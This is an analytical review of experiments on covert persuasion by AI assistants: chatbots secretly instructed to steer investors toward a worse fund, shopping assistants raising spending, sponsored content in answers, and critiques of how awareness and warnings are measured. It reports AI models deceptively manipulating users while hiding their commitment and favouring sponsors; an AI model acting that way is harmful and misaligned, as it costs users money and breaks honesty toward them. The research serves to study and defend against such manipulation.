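### A choice with a wrong answer

Only the reader can say which novel was the better choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by having people choose between two index funds (funds that follow a market index), one of which was better for everyone in the same position.

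Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how many to put into a fund, with the rest going into savings that earned nothing. Only then did they see the two providers' fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Both funds followed the same invented index, which rose by 30% or fell by 10% in each round. The final value was therefore:

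(amount paid in each round − fee per payment) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both providers, so only the first two parts affect which is better. For someone who invests 100 units a round, those parts give 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with Provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 with Provider B. Provider B is better by about 2%, whether the index rises or falls. For someone who invests 45 units, the figures are 39.13 and 37.83, so Provider A is better. Provider B becomes the better choice between 66 and 67 units.

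Economists call the worse fund "dominated" because the other fund, which tracks the same index, pays more whatever happens. No investor has a reason to prefer the dominated fund, whatever their tolerance for risk. If a chatbot increases the number of people who choose it, the chatbot has made them worse off, and the difference in fees measures their loss.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, and the researchers randomly assigned it a provider in its instructions. They instructed it to steer investors subtly toward that provider if they seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation, and never to mention this commitment. When the researchers gave the same model 1,000 versions of the problem and asked for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so confusion does not explain its bad advice.

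Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Each group had about 300 people, so the changes of 24 and 29 points are accurate to within about 7 points. Most investors sent the chatbot only one or two messages, and it replied in no more than three short sentences. Investors who knew that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice were not clearly less likely to follow its advice.

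Other investors took advice from people who could earn a bonus for selling one of the funds. When ordinary participants promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 35.2% when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund. The share was 38.4% when the promoters were participants who worked as financial advisers, but too few of them took part to tell whether the chatbot was more persuasive than they were.

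The chatbot could mislead even people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% picked the better fund, Provider B, without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial literacy may not be enough protection. However, many of these investors may have been right by luck, because the researchers also suggest that people may just look for the lower percentage fee, which leads them to Provider B. About 72% of those who invested less also chose Provider B, although it was the wrong choice for them. The chatbot may often have talked people out of a rule of thumb, which is easier than talking them out of an answer they understand.

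The stakes were also tiny. At 400 units to the pound, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested the maximum about 6 pence on average, and the average loss was never more than about 9 pence. Investors would have had to work this out, but they could see that the experiment involved only a few pounds. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully when investing their own savings, where a 2% difference on £50,000 would be £1,000.

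The experiment is stronger evidence that the chatbot's advice harmed investors than that they failed to notice its influence. Investors rated that influence at 3.39 out of 5 on average, so many of them knew it had affected their decision. Greubel and colleagues don't report asking whether the chatbot had favoured one provider. Investors whose chatbot promoted the dominated fund were a little less satisfied with its advice, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.08. Some may have sensed something was wrong, but most of them chose the worse fund anyway.

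### Paying more for a T-shirt

An assistant can also affect how much people spend. Zac and Gal describe a laboratory experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

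All the groups with an assistant spent more than the group with ordinary search, and the increase was largest with the customised version, at more than €1 on average. Amazon users rated the items these groups bought no higher. This suggests that participants paid more without getting better products, but the evidence is weaker than if they had chosen a dominated fund, because a star rating may not capture whether a T-shirt fits well or holds up to washing.

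Shoppers spent more with the unmodified assistants, even though nobody had told these assistants to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute the increase to the assistants favouring established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first. If they are right, a slant that nobody planned cost shoppers money. It would not be covert steering, since it had no concealed purpose, but shoppers would find it hard to notice because well-known brands are normal to recommend.

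Zac and Gal write that users did not detect the manipulation and that it worked below the threshold of conscious awareness. They report no detection rates, and one of their examples makes the second claim doubtful. The customised assistant asked a participant whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium" at a slightly higher price. The participant could see that the assistant was suggesting a more expensive shirt, but not that it had been instructed to do so. Participants who used an assistant also reported less trust than those who used search, yet spent more, so greater trust probably doesn't explain the higher spending.

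### Advertisements inside an answer

A company can sell advertising space around an assistant's answer or influence over the answer itself. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes the first approach, in which the answer stays unchanged and a matching advertisement appears separately. It compares people's preferences among versions that present the same question, answer and advertisement in different ways. An advertisement at the top, for instance, is easy to notice but delays the answer. These preferences can help designers, but they don't show whether the advertisement changed what anyone bought.

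People worry more about the second approach. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which over a third of the responses brought up trust and objectivity. One respondent feared that people who trust AI "often fail to notice" hidden advertisements and make biased choices. The survey, which the paper describes as exploratory, can show only that some people expected the problem.

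Models may also favour sponsors more than users would accept. Greubel and colleagues cite an evaluation by Wu and colleagues (2026), which found that commercial incentives can lead models to recommend more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. The evaluation did not test how shoppers respond to what the models write.

Of these studies, the e-book experiment comes closest to testing how the two approaches affect choices. Its neutral assistant gave the sponsored book a better position but described every book the same way, and hardly anyone's choice changed. Once the sponsorship affected the wording, most participants chose a sponsored book. This suggests that an advertisement beside an unchanged answer is less of a concern than payment that alters the answer. But the sponsored books were part of the assistant's recommendations, not separate advertisements, which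 can also contain persuasive language. Researchers could compare the approaches directly by showing shoppers the same sales pitch either in a box next to a neutral answer or as part of the answer, and measuring which sells more.

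## How is awareness measured, and can the answers be trusted?

Claims that people didn't notice a slant, or didn't know it had influenced them, nearly always rest on their answers to a short survey after the task. Four questions from the writing and e-book experiments are typical:

| Wording | Study | Object of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" | Jakesch and colleagues | Slant |
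| "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument" | Jakesch and colleagues | Influence |
| "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" | Salvi and colleagues | Slant |
| "Which of these books did the AI shopping assistant seem to be biased towards?" | Salvi and colleagues | The direction of the slant |

Ana could also miss that her view had changed since she started writing, or that somebody wanted it to change, but none of these questions covers either possibility. People often describe the results as showing more than the questions measured. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 writing studies, told Science News that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. His claim is about influence, and perhaps intent, but the clearest evidence from those studies is about slant.

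### What the wording can hide

Suppose Ana noticed that every suggestion supported the car closure, but thought each one was true and sensibly worded. Strictly, she should disagree that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", because they were reasonable but not balanced. She might agree anyway because each sentence was sensible, or choose the middle of the five options, and the researchers would then count her as unaware of the slant. Another writer might see no slant at all but disagree because the suggestions were clumsy, and the researchers would count that writer as aware of the slant.

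The rest of the survey may also have encouraged people to agree that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Many people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and this one appeared alongside other favorable statements about the assistant, such as that it understood what the participant wanted to say. Among participants whose view the assistant contradicted, more than half agreed and 30% disagreed. Up to a fifth chose the middle option, and nobody knows how many of them had noticed the slant.

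The statement about influence is even harder to interpret. A writer who borrowed one phrase could truthfully agree that the assistant had "inspired" her argument, even if her attitude stayed the same. Someone whose attitude had moved could disagree because the arguments felt like her own. Jakesch and colleagues interpret the answers as showing whether participants knew about the model's effect on their writing, which is not the same as its effect on their attitudes. They could check the answers about writing because their software recorded every suggestion that participants accepted, but they have no such record for attitudes. For example, it would be hard to believe someone who let the model write most of her post and then denied that it had affected her argument.

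People can also understand the word "bias" differently, and the e-book experiment contains good evidence that not all participants understood it as the researchers did. Even in the group that was warned and shown "Sponsored" labels, only 39.9% said they had noticed any bias. Some of the others may have overlooked both, but it is unlikely that all of them did. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the assistant's fairness. Some may have thought that a shop promoting its products isn't biased.

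If so, some people in the unlabelled groups may also have noticed the sales pitch and answered "no". An estimated 19% or more of the group with the openly persuasive assistant changed their choice without reporting any steering. That estimate assumes that people reported what they had noticed, and the labelled group gives a reason to doubt that.

Earlier questions may also have affected the answers, in either direction. Participants who used the chatbot answered eleven questions before the one about bias, including whether they had enjoyed using the assistant and felt in control. Having just praised it, they may have been reluctant to criticise it. But before the shopping began, the researchers had asked participants whether they worried that AI influences their decisions more than they realise, which could have made them more suspicious than usual.

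### Why people may not know what changed their minds

Better wording can fix many of the problems with questions about slant, because the slant was visible on the screen. But a question about influence asks people to identify a cause of their own judgement, and psychologists have long doubted that people can do this by introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review describes an experiment in which passers-by said which of four pairs of stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

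Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own judgements by picking a plausible cause, based on common ideas about why people do things, rather than by observing the actual cause. As evidence, they noted that people who only hear about a situation often name the same causes as people who were in it. On this account, people are right about what influenced them when the real cause is also a plausible one.

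This could explain why participants in the 2023 experiment reported more influence when they agreed with the assistant. They had also accepted more of its text, which made its influence seem plausible whether or not their attitudes had changed. An assistant that contradicts someone seems less likely to have influenced them, especially if they remember deleting its suggestions.

Experiments on "choice blindness" show that people can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some of their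 explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

The effect extends to opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of participants' answers about moral issues before they discussed them. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. Ana could therefore defend the closure sincerely, with good reasons, and still be wrong about how she came to support it.

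Critics have objected to both lines of research. Smith and Miller pointed out in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and Wilson often judged people's explanations against differences between groups. A participant who has seen only one version of a situation can't observe what she would have done in the other. The same applies to nearly every AI experiment, since each person writes or shops with only one assistant. A participant who says the assistant made no difference may be reasoning sensibly from too little evidence.

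Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, add that people in the stocking experiment may not have been responding to position. If they worked from left to right and compared each pair with the one before, the last pair may have seemed slightly better. Someone who said she chose it for its quality would then be describing her thinking correctly, even though the order had affected her judgment of its quality. Similarly, Ana could be right to say that the point about shuttle buses convinced her, even if she heard it only because the assistant was slanted.

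In choice blindness experiments, people may miss a swap because they had no strong preference, or notice it but keep quiet because accusing an experimenter of cheating is awkward. How researchers question people also matters. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but had an interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices, which suggests that people can often recover more about a decision than they report when asked a quick question.

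The critics show that people aren't always wrong about their reasons, but a single survey answer about influence is still weak evidence, whether the person reports influence or denies it. In the career-plan experiment, students with the neutral assistant reported slightly more influence than students with the biased one. The students may have been estimating how much an assistant ought to affect someone who consults it.

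### Perceived and actual influence of an algorithm

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured both how much an algorithm influenced people and how much they thought it had influenced them. In one experiment, 120 participants watched clouds of moving dots for one second each and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They made 30 estimates alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the right answer, the biased one overstated the rightward movement by about 25 percentage points on average, and the noisy one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

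On each trial, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after doing both, so they couldn't copy it. Any change in their own estimates had to come from what they had learned on earlier trials.

Participants overstated the rightward movement by an average of 0.6 points when working alone and 2.7 points with the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. At the end, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.44), although Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had influenced them equally.

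That calculation compares a shift in one direction with an improvement in accuracy, so the researchers had to put the two outcomes on a common scale. In one method, they standardised each person's three scores, one per algorithm, against each other. In the other, they divided the change by the person's baseline, which gives unstable results for anyone whose baseline bias was close to zero. Neither method showed a clear difference, but concluding that the influences were equal requires accepting one of these scales.

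Comparing the biased and noisy algorithms avoids this problem. Participants' estimates leaned further to the right with the biased algorithm than with the noisy one, which had no clear effect. Yet they did not rate the biased algorithm as clearly more influential. The gap in ratings was between −0.05 and 0.52 points, so they may have sensed a small difference.

Participants may have taken "influenced" to mean how much weight they gave each algorithm in the joint answers, which they had spent the experiment deciding. If so, and if they gave the accurate algorithm more weight, they were right to rate it as more influential. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, they would instead have rated it higher because people find it more plausible that they were influenced by a good adviser than by a bad one.

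Glickman and Sharot conclude that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect on them. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that participants' ratings were a poor guide to which algorithm had shifted their estimates. A seven-point rating can't show whether someone underestimated a shift of two percentage points, because the units are different. Glickman and Sharot also write in the abstract that being unaware made participants more susceptible, but they didn't vary awareness, so they couldn't test that.

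### How many people moved without reporting it?

Even when many participants deny being influenced and there is a clear average shift, the people who moved may have been aware of it. Some arithmetic, which is not in the studies, shows when these two findings are enough to conclude that they were unaware.

In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant produced a net shift of 10 percentage points in the survey, and between 20% and 34% of assisted participants reported influence. Take 100 people with that assistant and suppose that 27 of them reported influence, which is midway between the two figures. If ten people changed their answer because of the assistant, both columns below fit these totals:

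| | Everyone who moved reported influence | Nobody who moved reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Moved, reported influence | 10 | 0 |
| Moved, did not report influence | 0 | 10 |
| Did not move, reported influence | 17 | 27 |
| Did not move, did not report influence | 73 | 63 |

The totals therefore can't show whether any of the people who moved were unaware of the influence. Showing that some were would require more people to have moved than reported being influenced. That could have happened. For example, if the assistant won over 20 people and put off 10, then 30 people moved, and at least three of them didn't report being influenced.

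An average shift of half a point on a five-point scale, about what Dolan describes for standardised testing, can be more informative. Suppose that 25% of the people who had the assistant reported influence. The smallest share who moved without reporting it depends on how the average came about:

| How the half-point average arose | Share who moved | Minimum who moved without reporting influence |
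|---|---|---|
| Everyone's view shifted by half a point | 100% | 75% |
| Half moved one point | 50% | 25% |
| A quarter moved two points | 25% | 0% |
| 60% moved one point toward the assistant and 10% one point away | 70% | 45% |

(In the first row, the shift is in people's underlying views, since they can only give whole-number answers.)

Jumps of two points seem unlikely after writing one short essay, so a half-point shift would be better evidence of unreported influence than the ten-point difference from 2023. But the 25% is an assumption, because Dolan reports only that most participants denied the influence. If 45% had reported it and half the group had moved one point, the minimum share who moved without reporting the influence would be only 5%. Even a high minimum would show only that people didn't report the influence, and they might have if the question had been clearer.

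Researchers could compare the attitudes of participants who deny being influenced with those of the control group. That would be useful but not decisive, because the people who deny influence are not a random sample. They may have started with firmer opinions or agreed with the assistant less, and researchers can't identify similar people in the control group because that group never answered the question about influence.

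### Seeing bias that isn't there

A detection rate can also be too high, because some people report a slant whether or not there is one. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), the researchers saw no evidence of bias in the suggestions from two writing tools, but several participants reported bias. The researchers attribute this at least partly to what participants, many of whom worked in related fields, had heard about AI bias.

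Some of these reports may have been accurate. The survey asked about "biased or sensitive" suggestions, so even a fair suggestion on a sensitive subject would have counted. One participant received suggestions mostly about academic work, including a long tirade from a graduate student. Those suggestions could show a bias toward a topic, which a search for unfair opinions would miss.

The e-book experiment allows a rough estimate of the problem. In the group with the openly persuasive assistant, 22.3% of participants reported bias. On average, 80.1% of the books they named were really sponsored. Everyone else scored zero, so the overall detection score was:

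0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%

This score gives partial credit, so it is not quite the share of people who caught the assistant promoting sponsored books. Someone who named two books, only one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

All five groups saw promoted books, so we don't know how often people would have reported bias without promotion. The closest substitutes are the two groups in which the software put sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them. With the neutral assistant, 10.7% reported bias, and 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, and 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Most of these people were probably reacting to something other than the sponsorship.

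Salvi and colleagues don't correct their detection rates for false alarms, but a simple calculation shows how much a correction might matter. Suppose a share t of the group with the persuasive assistant noticed the promotion, and 10.7% of the rest reported bias anyway:

t + 0.107 × (1 − t) = 0.223, so t ≈ 0.13

On this assumption, about 13% noticed. The books people named give another estimate. If those who noticed named only sponsored books, and those who raised false alarms named a sponsored book 20% of the time, then about three-quarters of the reports were genuine (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%), or about 17% of the group. Both estimates are below the raw figure of 22.3%. But neither corrects for people who noticed the promotion and didn't call it bias, so the true share could be higher or lower than the raw figure.

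Researchers should ask people what the assistant favoured, as well as whether it was biased, because the answers can reveal awareness that reports of bias alone do not. When the assistant concealed its aim, 14.6% of people reported bias, which is not clearly more than the 10.7% with the neutral assistant. But 68% of the books named as favoured were sponsored, compared with 37.6% in the neutral group, so some people must have noticed the concealed steering.

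### A better test

Newell and Shanks propose that a test of awareness should be reliable, cover what affects the behaviour, be given as soon as possible, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever people know. A vague question at the end of a survey often fails to meet the last three criteria.

The simplest improvement would be to add a comparison group that writes about the car closure with a balanced assistant. Everyone would then say whether the suggestions had favoured the closure, opposed it or favoured neither side. If 40% of those with the favourable assistant said it had favoured the closure, and 30% of those with the balanced assistant said the same, only the 10-point difference would be evidence of noticing. About 180 people in each group, fewer than half as many as in each group of the e-book experiment, would be enough to give researchers an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate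 of 22% from one of 11%.

Paying participants for correct answers would make the test more sensitive, since people who had noticed bias would have a reason to report it. Researchers would also have to pay people for correctly saying that a balanced assistant was balanced, or participants could earn money by always claiming to see bias. Researchers should announce the payment only after the writing is finished. Otherwise, participants will look for bias from the start, and the test will measure how well they can find it when they try.

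To study awareness of change, researchers need each person's earlier opinion and a control group, because people's judgements can drift without any outside influence. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Their share of "more sad" answers fell from 52.2% in the first block of trials to 49.2% in later ones before any AI was involved, then rose to 56.3% when they worked with an AI biased toward sadness.

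In another experiment, participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed White men, and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%, so repeating the task probably did not cause the increase.

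Besides testing whether people remember their earlier opinions, researchers could ask them what they would have answered if they had written without the assistant. This would measure awareness of influence in the same units as the influence itself. Suppose the slanted group averages 3.5 on a five-point scale and the control group 3.0. If the slanted group's guesses average 3.4, its members acknowledge on average only 0.1 of the 0.5 points that the assistant moved them. This comparison would show the group's average error, which a rating from "not at all" to "very much" can't, though it wouldn't identify which individuals were mistaken.

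Asking questions during the task would reduce forgetting. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people report their thoughts most accurately while still attending to them, and often guess when asked later about causes. But a question about bias halfway through a post would make many writers suspicious. Researchers could interrupt only a randomly chosen third of the participants and measure how far everyone's attitudes moved. They could then study what people notice in the interrupted group, and use the others to estimate how much the assistant influences people who had no such hint.

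## Does noticing the slant, or being warned of it, protect people?

If Ana had noticed that her assistant favoured the closure, she could have discounted its sentences or switched it off. Researchers can't easily establish whether noticing would have protected her, because they can randomly assign who gets a slanted assistant and who receives a warning, but not who notices the slant.

### People who noticed moved about as much

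In Fisher and colleagues' experiment with partisan chatbots, participants who reported noticing bias shifted their opinions and budgets about as much as those who didn't. Noticing may still offer some protection, because the people who noticed may have differed from the others in ways that hid its effect.

For example, a chatbot that pushes harder is easier to notice and probably also more persuasive. Suppose that 100 people have a strongly slanted conversation and 100 a mildly slanted one, and that noticing the slant reduces its influence by 40%:

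| Conversation | Noticed the slant | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly slanted | 75 people, who move 5.4 points | 25 people, who move 9 points |
| Mildly slanted | 25 people, who move 1.8 points | 75 people, who move 3 points |
| Average | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

The averages are identical even though noticing protected everyone who did it. The opposite error is also possible. If sceptical people are both more likely to suspect bias and harder to persuade, noticing will seem to protect people even if it does nothing. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't treat noticing as a cause, and that they may have had too few participants to find a difference.

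Their analysis may have had another weakness. They scored opinion changes on a scale from liberal to conservative, so resisting the liberal chatbot would make a person's score more conservative, and resisting the conservative chatbot would make it more liberal. They describe adding noticing the slant to their model as a control variable. If they used a single term for both chatbots, the two kinds of resistance would tend to cancel out.

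The same question applies to Fisher and colleagues' finding that knowledge of AI may protect people. About 40% of participants said they knew more about AI than most people. Among Democrats discussing policies that conservatives support, those who said this had less than half the odds of a more conservative shift (a coefficient of −0.79). Fisher and colleagues take this to mean that the biased chatbots affected them less. But unless the statistical model allowed the effect of AI knowledge to differ between chatbots, the coefficient shows only that these Democrats moved in a more liberal direction than the others. That would mean they resisted the conservative chatbot more but went along more with the liberal one.

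The finding is also the only result from about twelve such tests to pass the 5% threshold. Two more passed a 10% threshold, which about one test in twelve would pass by chance. Fisher and colleagues call the result "hypothesis-generating", and it weakly supports their suggestion that AI education could be more robust than changing the models.

### Following an assistant known to make mistakes

Tasks with right answers make it easier to tell whether noticing helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to imagine they were doctors and classify pictures of tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 but wrong on all ten samples of one type, in which the two colours were split 60 to 40. Participants then classified another 25 samples without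 the AI.

The task was easy. In the third experiment, which had 243 participants, people working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while people who had the AI and no warning misclassified 35%. Yet about 81% of this second group said they had noticed the AI making errors, and they estimated its error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%.

Some people who noticed must still have followed the assistant's bad advice. Even if everyone who didn't notice had accepted every wrong recommendation, they would account for only 19 of the 35 percentage points. Someone who knows that an assistant is wrong about one time in five still doesn't know which recommendations to reject. Similarly, Ana could believe that writing assistants are often slanted and still accept a suggested sentence because nothing about it looks wrong.

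Working with this AI didn't seem to lower people's trust either. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants who had used it rated their trust in medical AI at about 6.3, compared with 5.8 among those who had worked alone. The difference is small, and everyone who worked alone had received a warning, compared with only half of those who used the AI. The AI was also right most of the time, and the researchers had kept its errors out of the first ten samples to avoid a bad first impression, citing earlier studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start became less willing to follow it.

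### The same warning with different results

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in all three experiments. In the first, with 175 students, they told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. These statements mean the same thing, but during the AI-assisted trials the first group misclassified 13% of the problem samples and the second 20%. A group told neither misclassified 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the second half of those trials.

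The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The wording was the same both times:

| Misclassified problem samples | AI on, with warning | AI on, no warning | AI off, with warning | AI off, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third experiment | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the second experiment, the warning reduced errors substantially while the AI was on. In the third, it made almost no difference until the AI was off. But the samples were small enough that chance could explain why the results differed. With the AI on, the warning reduced errors by between about 3 and 22 percentage points in the second experiment, while its effect in the third was between a 15-point reduction and a 9-point increase. A true reduction of 8 points, for example, would fit both ranges.

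Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped people once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. However, people who had never used the AI misclassified 6% of the problem samples, the warned group's rate was 9 points higher, and the unwarned group's was another 9 points above that. The experiment can't show that the first gap is zero and the second is real. The warning probably removed some of the AI's lasting influence, but not all of it.

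### A label on sponsored books

The e-book experiment tested a kind of disclosure that shops already use. Salvi and colleagues told one group of shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the group that had the same persuasive chatbot but no disclosure. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the estimated difference ranged from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8 points.

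Salvi and colleagues conclude that existing transparency mechanisms may be insufficient. All of these figures support that conclusion, since even a 15-point fall would leave most of the assistant's influence in place. But the result does not show that the label had no effect. Without the disclosure, the persuasive assistant's share was 34.4 points higher than the neutral one's. If the disclosure had removed a quarter of that gap, an experiment of this size and strictness would have found a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

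The label raised the share of people who reported bias by 17.6 percentage points, and those who reported it named the right books more often than not. Because the researchers decided who saw the label, these results allow a rough estimate of the effect of noticing. If the label worked only by making more people notice the bias, the 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices would mean that about a third of the extra 17.6% who noticed switched to another book. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, with a range from none of them to about 70%. Some people may also have reacted to the label without reporting bias, and the researchers ran the two groups a few weeks apart instead of randomly assigning people between them. Still, a small average effect is compatible with real protection for the minority who notice.

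The assistant described the books just as persuasively with the label as without it, and in some conversations it presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Shoppers who saw the label therefore had to discount the sales pitch themselves.

After participants had chosen, Salvi and colleagues also told all of them about the sponsorship and let them reconsider whether to keep the book or take $1. In each of the three groups with a persuasive assistant, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Among the 404 people with the openly persuasive assistant and no label, about 152 had kept their book at first, and 26 of them (roughly one in six) now gave it up. Another 5 people decided to keep their book after all.

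More than one in six may have regretted being steered, since participants could not exchange their book for another one, and some may have felt misled but still preferred the book to a dollar. The 5-point fall is also an unreliable measure of how far the debriefing undid the persuasion. The share fell by 3.2 points even in the group whose assistant had described every book neutrally, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. Some people may have disliked learning that the shop had promoted certain books.

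### A warning that reduced political persuasion

The best evidence that warnings work comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI tried to change participants' political views over at least three exchanges. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

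In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. On a 100-point scale, those who had read the warning ended up 1.8 points less favourable to the AI's side than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points, although the interval just included zero. A more specific warning, which added that the AI was instructed to make the participant agree or disagree with a particular statement, reduced it by 3.5 points.

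The warnings had no clear effect on trust in AI generally. This null result is more informative than the one in the e-book experiment, because the interval rules out a fall in trust of more than 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The evidence that warnings reduced it is convincing, but the percentage depends on how they measured and averaged the change.

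The study compared each person's opinion before and after the conversation, but it had no group that went without a persuasive conversation. The AI argued against each participant's first answer unless it was near the middle of the scale. Someone who happens to give an unusually strong answer the first time, such as 85 out of 100, will tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody argues with her. This design counts some of that drift as persuasion. The drift should be about the same with and without a warning, so the difference between the groups is still a fair measure of the warning's effect. But the drift inflates the total change, so the warning's effect looks too small as a share of it.

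The averaging probably works in the opposite direction. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), about 24% of the average change of 8.42 points without a warning. If 3 of those 8.42 points were drift, the warnings would have removed 38% of the remaining 5.42 points.

The reported 48% is higher because the researchers first calculated a percentage for each topic and type of warning, then averaged the percentages. For example, if a warning reduces the change from 4 points to 2 on one topic and from 12 to 9 on another, the average of the two percentages is 37.5%, but the total change falls by only 31%. The second experiment also had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and condition, which can inflate the average. When the group without a warning happens to change a lot, the warning's percentage effect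 looks larger and its margin of error looks smaller, so the analysis gives that estimate more weight. This is much less of a problem in the first experiment, which had about 500 people in each group.

The 24% figure is imprecise because the baseline of 8.42 points is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. A reduction of between a quarter and a half seems a reasonable summary.

Some of the reduction may also come from people who had just read that AI can manipulate people and were reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds. In the first experiment, participants also chose which charity should receive a donation. Such reluctance probably affects that choice less, but Orchinik and Rand combined it with four survey questions into one outcome and don't report it separately.

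### Disclosed interests and a disclosed AI

Telling people that an adviser has something to gain is a different kind of warning, because they learn the motive but not how the advice may be slanted. In the financial experiment by Greubel and colleagues, telling investors about the bank's interest raised the share who chose the better fund by less than one percentage point when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot had misled about 29 in every 100 investors, and with about 300 people in each group, the disclosure is unlikely to have helped more than about 8 in every 100.

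The assistant that recommended Murakami novels influenced participants even though they all knew it acted for a seller. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more they would have followed an assistant that seemed independent.

A label that says only that the source is an AI probably offers less protection. The chatbot in the election study by Lin and colleagues persuaded voters who knew it was an AI, and the one that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with debaters was less persuasive when it seemed more human. Neither experiment randomly assigned a label, so they can't show how much a label would reduce persuasion. But they give little reason to think an AI must pass for a person to persuade. Ana would also learn nothing about slant from such a label, since she already knows that an AI suggested the sentences.

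### Do the results on warnings conflict?

In the 2026 writing study led by Williams-Ceci, telling people about the assistant's slant before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. This seems to contradict Orchinik and Rand, who found that a few sentences of warning made a clear difference.

One possible explanation is that writing with suggestions influences people differently from talking to a chatbot. If a chatbot argues with Ana, a warning gives her a reason to discount its arguments. But if an assistant helps her write a post, self-perception or biased scanning could still change her view, because a warning doesn't change what she wrote or supply the arguments the assistant left out. This could explain why debriefing people after they wrote did not help.

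However, the e-book assistant and the financial chatbot also influenced people through conversation, and disclosure made no clear difference in either experiment. The difference between writing and conversation therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless persuasion about products also works differently from persuasion about politics. It might, because most people already have some view on the death penalty that they can defend, whereas a shopper who doesn't know any of the five books on her screen has little else to go on if she distrusts the assistant.

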